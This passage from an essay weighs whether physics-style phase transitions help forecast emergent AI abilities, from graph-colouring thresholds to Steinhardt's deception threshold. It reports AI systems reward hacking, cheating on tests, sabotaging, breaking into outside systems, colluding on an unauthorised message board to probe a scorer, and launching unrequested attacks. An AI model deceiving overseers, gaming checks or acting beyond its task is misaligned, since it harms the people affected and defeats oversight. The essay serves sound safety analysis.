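Here, depth corresponds to the size of the system and the quality of the heuristic to the control parameter. Below the threshold, a tree ten times as deep takes about ten times the work. Above it, a slightly worse heuristic makes a deep search infeasible. On trees ten levels deep, the 11 per cent heuristic examines about 39 nodes and the 9 per cent heuristic about 24. At a hundred levels the gap exceeds a thousandfold, which a developer who had tested only at ten levels would probably not expect.

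### Where the hard problems are

The analogy had its clearest success with the related question of which examples of NP-complete problems take so long to solve. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to a large family for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case, yet programs solve many examples of these problems quickly. In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are*, Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor (1991) found that the slow examples cluster around a critical value of a simple quantity.

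One of their problems is to give each node of a graph one of three colours so that no two linked nodes match. A rough count shows why a threshold exists. A graph of N nodes has 3^N possible colourings. A random link joins two nodes of the same colour about a third of the time, so with c links per node, cN/2 links in all, the expected number of valid colourings is

3^N · (2/3)^(cN/2)

For 100 nodes, the expected number of 3-colorings is about 4,900 at c = 5 and 0.000008 at c = 6. It falls below 1 at c ≈ 5.4, about where Cheeseman and colleagues saw solutions disappear. The match is partly luck, because this kind of count generally overestimates the threshold, as it did for the perceptron, and because they had simplified their graphs first.

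Below the threshold there are so many solutions that a program soon finds one. Far above it, a program runs into contradictions early, so it can quickly establish that no solution exists. Near the threshold, many partial colourings look right until they are almost complete, and a program that reaches one may have to go back to the beginning.

A program can simplify a graph by deleting any node with fewer than three neighbours, because one of the three colours will always be left for it. A few such rules made every "hard" graph that the researchers had constructed by hand trivial to colour. Most graphs in earlier studies fell far from the threshold once simplified, which is why those studies had concluded that colouring was almost always easy.

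The threshold can also change with problem size. The Hamilton circuit problem is to find a closed route that visits every node once. The theoretical threshold for N nodes is ln N + ln ln N links per node, or 6.1 for 100 nodes and 8.8 for 1,000, and the experiments matched this. But Cheeseman and colleagues also found that some Hamilton problems well away from the threshold take exponentially long to solve, so distance from the critical value does not guarantee an easy problem. Their evidence on colouring is also limited near the critical point. They ran about five trials per point and left out the transition region when measuring how often solutions exist, because those runs took too much computing time.

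Later work strengthened the finding. Hogg (1996), in *Phase Transitions*, reports that the hard cases occur at the same critical values for a wide range of search methods, so the pattern comes from the problems rather than from any one program. The transition also becomes more abrupt in larger problems. In *Stochastic Search and Phase Transitions* (1995), Bart Selman credits experiments at the critical ratio with new insights into randomized search methods.

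Before running a search, anyone with a colouring problem can use this forecast to estimate whether it will be hard, by simplifying the problem and counting the links. The researchers had three advantages that forecasters of language models lack: a control parameter separate from size, instances they could generate at random, and programs that ran in minutes at many sizes.

### Connecting what a model has read

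In *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024), Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues again applied the random graph to machine learning, this time with the links in the training data. They invented a small formal language with 900 entities (words such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes. An entity can be paired only with properties of its own class, so a man can walk but a telephone cannot. They trained a small transformer on newly generated sentences from this language and asked it to write valid sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and write sentences containing given words.

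The training data contain only some of the valid pairs. Suppose they include "men walk", "men are stoic" and "lawyers walk". Lawyers and men share a property, so the model could infer that lawyers may be stoic, even though that pair is not in the data. In the graph, a link joins each entity to each property it appears with in the data, and the inference is possible when a path connects the entity to the property. Once there are enough links, most of a class forms one connected part, and the model could in principle infer nearly all of the class's valid pairs.

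In the theory, this threshold is about the square root of the product of the number of entities and the number of properties. For a class of 90 entities and 1,800 properties, that is about 400 links out of 162,000 possible pairs. If training adds links at a steady rate, four times as many properties should double the training needed to reach the threshold.

The model learned grammar within about 100 training steps. At about 1,000 steps it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. It learned descriptive properties last. Accuracy on these stayed slightly above 10 per cent, the rate for guessing among ten classes, and later climbed to 30 or 35 per cent. Lubana and colleagues calculate that a model relying on memorised pairs could have reached 20 per cent at best, so this model must have been inferring pairs it had not seen.

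When Lubana and colleagues varied the number of descriptive properties, the start of this climb moved as the square root of that number, as predicted. The point at which the model learned to unscramble descriptive sentences also followed a power law, but with an exponent of 1.5, so quadrupling the number of properties delayed it eightfold. Doubling the number of entities moved the unscrambling exponent close to 2 and left the exponent for the climb at 0.5. They have no explanation for the unscrambling results but suspect an interaction with other things the model has to learn.

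The theory therefore predicted when the model would learn a structure in its data, but not when it would perform a task that depends on that structure, which is what developers usually want to know. Lubana and colleagues also tested how the threshold moves when the language changes, which is easier than predicting the training step at which it occurs. They knew the graph because they had written the language, but nobody has such a graph for the text used to train commercial models.

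### A bet without terms

Steinhardt's forecasts concern those commercial models directly. In a footnote to his main post of January 2022, he offered to bet any reader that there would be more phase transitions. He did not say what would count as one, so the winner would depend on the definition used.

If any new behaviour in larger models counts, Steinhardt's forecast came true within months. His later example, in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. This made small models worse at several tasks and helped only very large ones. If the change has to be sharp, as his definition of a phase transition requires, the result depends on disputes about scoring, and the survey of more than a thousand finished models that found only continuous curves is evidence against the forecast. If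 it has to be a phase transition in the physicists' sense, nobody has yet shown one in a large language model.

His claim that trends in AI should break "more and more often" is stronger than the bet, and a broad index of ability can test it better than a list of examples.

His five-year test of whether machine learning has laws of its own, also from early 2022, ends in about January 2027. To pass, researchers must find important, robust phenomena, and these must survive repeated phase transitions.

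Researchers have probably fulfilled the first half of his forecast. Two months after he wrote, Olsson and colleagues published their work on induction heads, which found the same abrupt change in every model they studied with more than one layer. Others later used facts known before training to predict when the change happens. The scaling laws for loss are at least as robust, but they date from 2020, so they don't count as a discovery made after his forecast.

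The second half is harder to settle because nobody agreed in advance on which changes a phenomenon had to survive. One example comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It estimates the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of this length at about 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Growth stayed roughly exponential, but a forecast that extended the older rate would have been far too low. Steinhardt's wording does not cover a regularity that keeps its form while its constants change.

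### Deception as a threshold

Steinhardt's 2023 post, *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*, is more specific and offers two principles for guessing what will emerge. The first is that an ability that would lower the training loss will probably appear, even if present models show little of it. The second is that complex strategies tend to replace simple ones as models grow and train on more and better data. The first principle accounts for arithmetic and learning from the prompt, since both help to predict text. Steinhardt says it accounts less clearly for chain-of-thought reasoning, so he added the second.

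From these he forecast two abilities, deception and optimisation. He defines deception as fooling or manipulating a human supervisor instead of doing the task, because that earns the same reward or a better one. The definition doesn't require intent. Optimisation is choosing among a wide range of actions by their long-term consequences. He gave a probability above 50 per cent that both would lead to reward hacking in future models, meaning that the models would score well by a route the designers did not want.

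He gives a reason to expect deception to arrive suddenly. Suppose people rate a model's answers from 1 to 7. A good honest answer earns 6, a deception that nobody notices earns 6.5, and one that somebody catches earns 1. If the model can deceive successfully with probability p, deception pays when

6.5p + 1·(1 − p) > 6

which gives p > 91 per cent. A model that would succeed 90 per cent of the time gains nothing by trying, and one that would succeed 92 per cent of the time gains by trying always. The ability to deceive can therefore grow gradually while the behaviour stays at zero.

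Steinhardt adds that the real change would be smoother, because some questions are easier to deceive people about than others. In an invented example, the chance of success varies evenly across questions over a range of 20 percentage points. When the average is 80 per cent, no question is above the 91 per cent threshold. At an average of 85 per cent, about a fifth are, and at 90 per cent, almost half. The share above the threshold rises steeply instead of jumping from none to all, and the easiest questions cross it well before the average does.

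This threshold comes from how answers are scored, not from the physics of large systems, and it would exist for a model of any size. Deception would appear at the threshold only if training finds the strategy with the highest reward. A model that never tries deception gets no reward for it, so deception might not appear until some point past the threshold.

Steinhardt already had mixed evidence on whether reward hacking appears sharply or smoothly. He cites a 2022 study by Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and himself in which reward hacking emerged as agents got more training time, larger networks or finer control over their actions. He also cites Leo Gao and colleagues, who found in the same year that overfitting to a learned reward followed smooth scaling laws. Reward hacking was therefore a known problem that was trending upward, and an Engineer in Steinhardt's sense could have forecast more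 of it by extrapolating the trend.

### What models did in 2025 and 2026

The forecast of reward hacking has come true. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that more capable models reward hack in more sophisticated ways and that models increasingly cheat on tests. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI. It describes growth but gives no size below which the behaviour is absent.

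In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in coding environments from the company's real training, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards actions that score highly. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that models that discovered how to hack the reward then became misaligned on unrelated tests, with behaviours including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. As with the fine-tuned models in the previous section, the experiment varied the amount and kind of training but not the models' size, so it is weak evidence about scale.

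*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a reproduction of Anthropic's work on reward hacking and misalignment. They trained openly available models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on competitive programming problems. Reward hacking appeared consistently, but wider misalignment appeared less reliably than in Anthropic's results. The presence of reward hacking across this range of sizes suggests that the training environment matters more than any critical number of parameters.

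In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents took part, after exchanging tens of thousands of messages on an unauthorised message board. METR judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This is close to the optimisation Steinhardt described, in which a system takes a wide range of actions to raise a score. But one incident is not enough to tell whether the ability behind it arrived suddenly.

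*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports AISI's results for two models. An early version of Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent. The increase is large, but the older model already showed the behaviour. If such an attack took ten independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 76 to 88 per cent would produce the whole difference. Telling a threshold from steady progress would require results from more models between the two, or scores for the separate steps.

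None of this quite matches Steinhardt's definition of deception. His threshold concerns a person who might notice and give a low rating, whereas a model that cheats on an automatic test fools a program. Reward hacking without a human judge faces no 91 per cent threshold unless the developer checks for and penalises it. This may be one reason it spread gradually.

### Broad trends and single tests

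A large transition in general ability should produce a jump, or at least a bend, in a broad average. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports growth of about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. In September 2026, it estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024.

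The index therefore bent upwards once, around 2024, and has risen at a steady rate since. A line drawn through the scores at the end of 2024 would have predicted later scores well for almost two years. Steinhardt expected trends to break more and more often, but this one has not broken again.

An index can rise smoothly while scores on individual tests jump, just as loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear suddenly, both in Ganguli and colleagues' argument and in the quantisation model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, the best score was 0.5 per cent at its release in March 2026, 30 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. The Epoch index stayed on its trend line over the same six months. However, on the day of the September result, Astra also scored 99.9 per cent with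 different software for managing its context. That difference is larger than the gain from July to September, so the curve reflects the test conditions as well as the model.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI reported that models' hacking ability had risen above the trend it had measured earlier. Extrapolating that trend had underestimated progress, which is the mistake Steinhardt warned against. But faster improvement at tasks that models could already partly do is a different kind of surprise from a new behaviour, and it calls for frequent measurement more than a theory of phases.

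### Something new, what it is, and when

A forecast drawn from "more is different" can make three separate claims, and the record differs for each.

The forecast that new behaviour would appear has held up. Models in 2026 do things that models in 2022 could not, and people who dismissed scenarios because the models of the time were incapable of them were often wrong. The physics analogy contributed only a little to this success. Huberman and Hogg showed that small systems can mislead, and Anderson gave the general idea its name, but a forecaster could have reached the same conclusion from the history of machine learning. The forecast is also hard to refute, because a sufficiently large model used for enough purposes will nearly always show some new behaviour.

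The physics analogy is almost no help in predicting what the new behaviour will be. The theory of magnets, for example, does not imply that a language model will learn to cheat on tests. Steinhardt based his best forecast on what training rewards and on his two principles, and that reasoning would work just as well if every ability grew gradually. His first principle also predicts too many abilities. As he points out in a footnote, the loss may stop falling before a useful ability appears, or other abilities may reduce it enough without that one.

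Physicists have been best at predicting when a transition will occur, but only in systems whose structure they knew. They could calculate thresholds of one link per node for a random graph, 5.4 for a colouring problem, and about 276 examples for a copying network, and they could predict that the threshold in an invented language scales with the square root of the number of concepts. No one has used the theory to correctly predict the size at which a commercial model would gain an ability. Forecasts of that kind have come from measured trends or from statistics of the training data. To make one from the theory, a physicist would first need a control parameter and an order parameter for the ability, and researchers have neither for most abilities that people worry about.

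The first claim gives safety planners a reason to keep testing for abilities that earlier models lacked, and to discount the argument that a danger is unreal because no current model shows it. It does not justify a particular limit on model size or training computation. Such a limit may be sensible on other grounds, but it is not a critical point, so there is no reason to expect a model slightly below it to behave differently from one slightly above.

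Developers could make more practical use of Steinhardt's arithmetic. In his example, a developer who waits for deception to occur will see none until the model's chance of success nears 91 per cent. The developer can instead instruct the model to deceive the raters in a controlled test and record how often it succeeds. If successive models succeeded 60, 75 and 85 per cent of the time, the developer would know they were nearing the threshold while unprompted deception was still absent. The developer also has some control over the threshold, which equals the honest rating minus the rating when caught, divided by the undetected rating minus the rating when caught. Raising the rating when caught from 1 to 3 therefore lowers the threshold from 91 to 86 per cent. Better checking lowers the chance of success at any level of ability. The test works only if the model tries as hard to deceive when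 instructed as it would unprompted.
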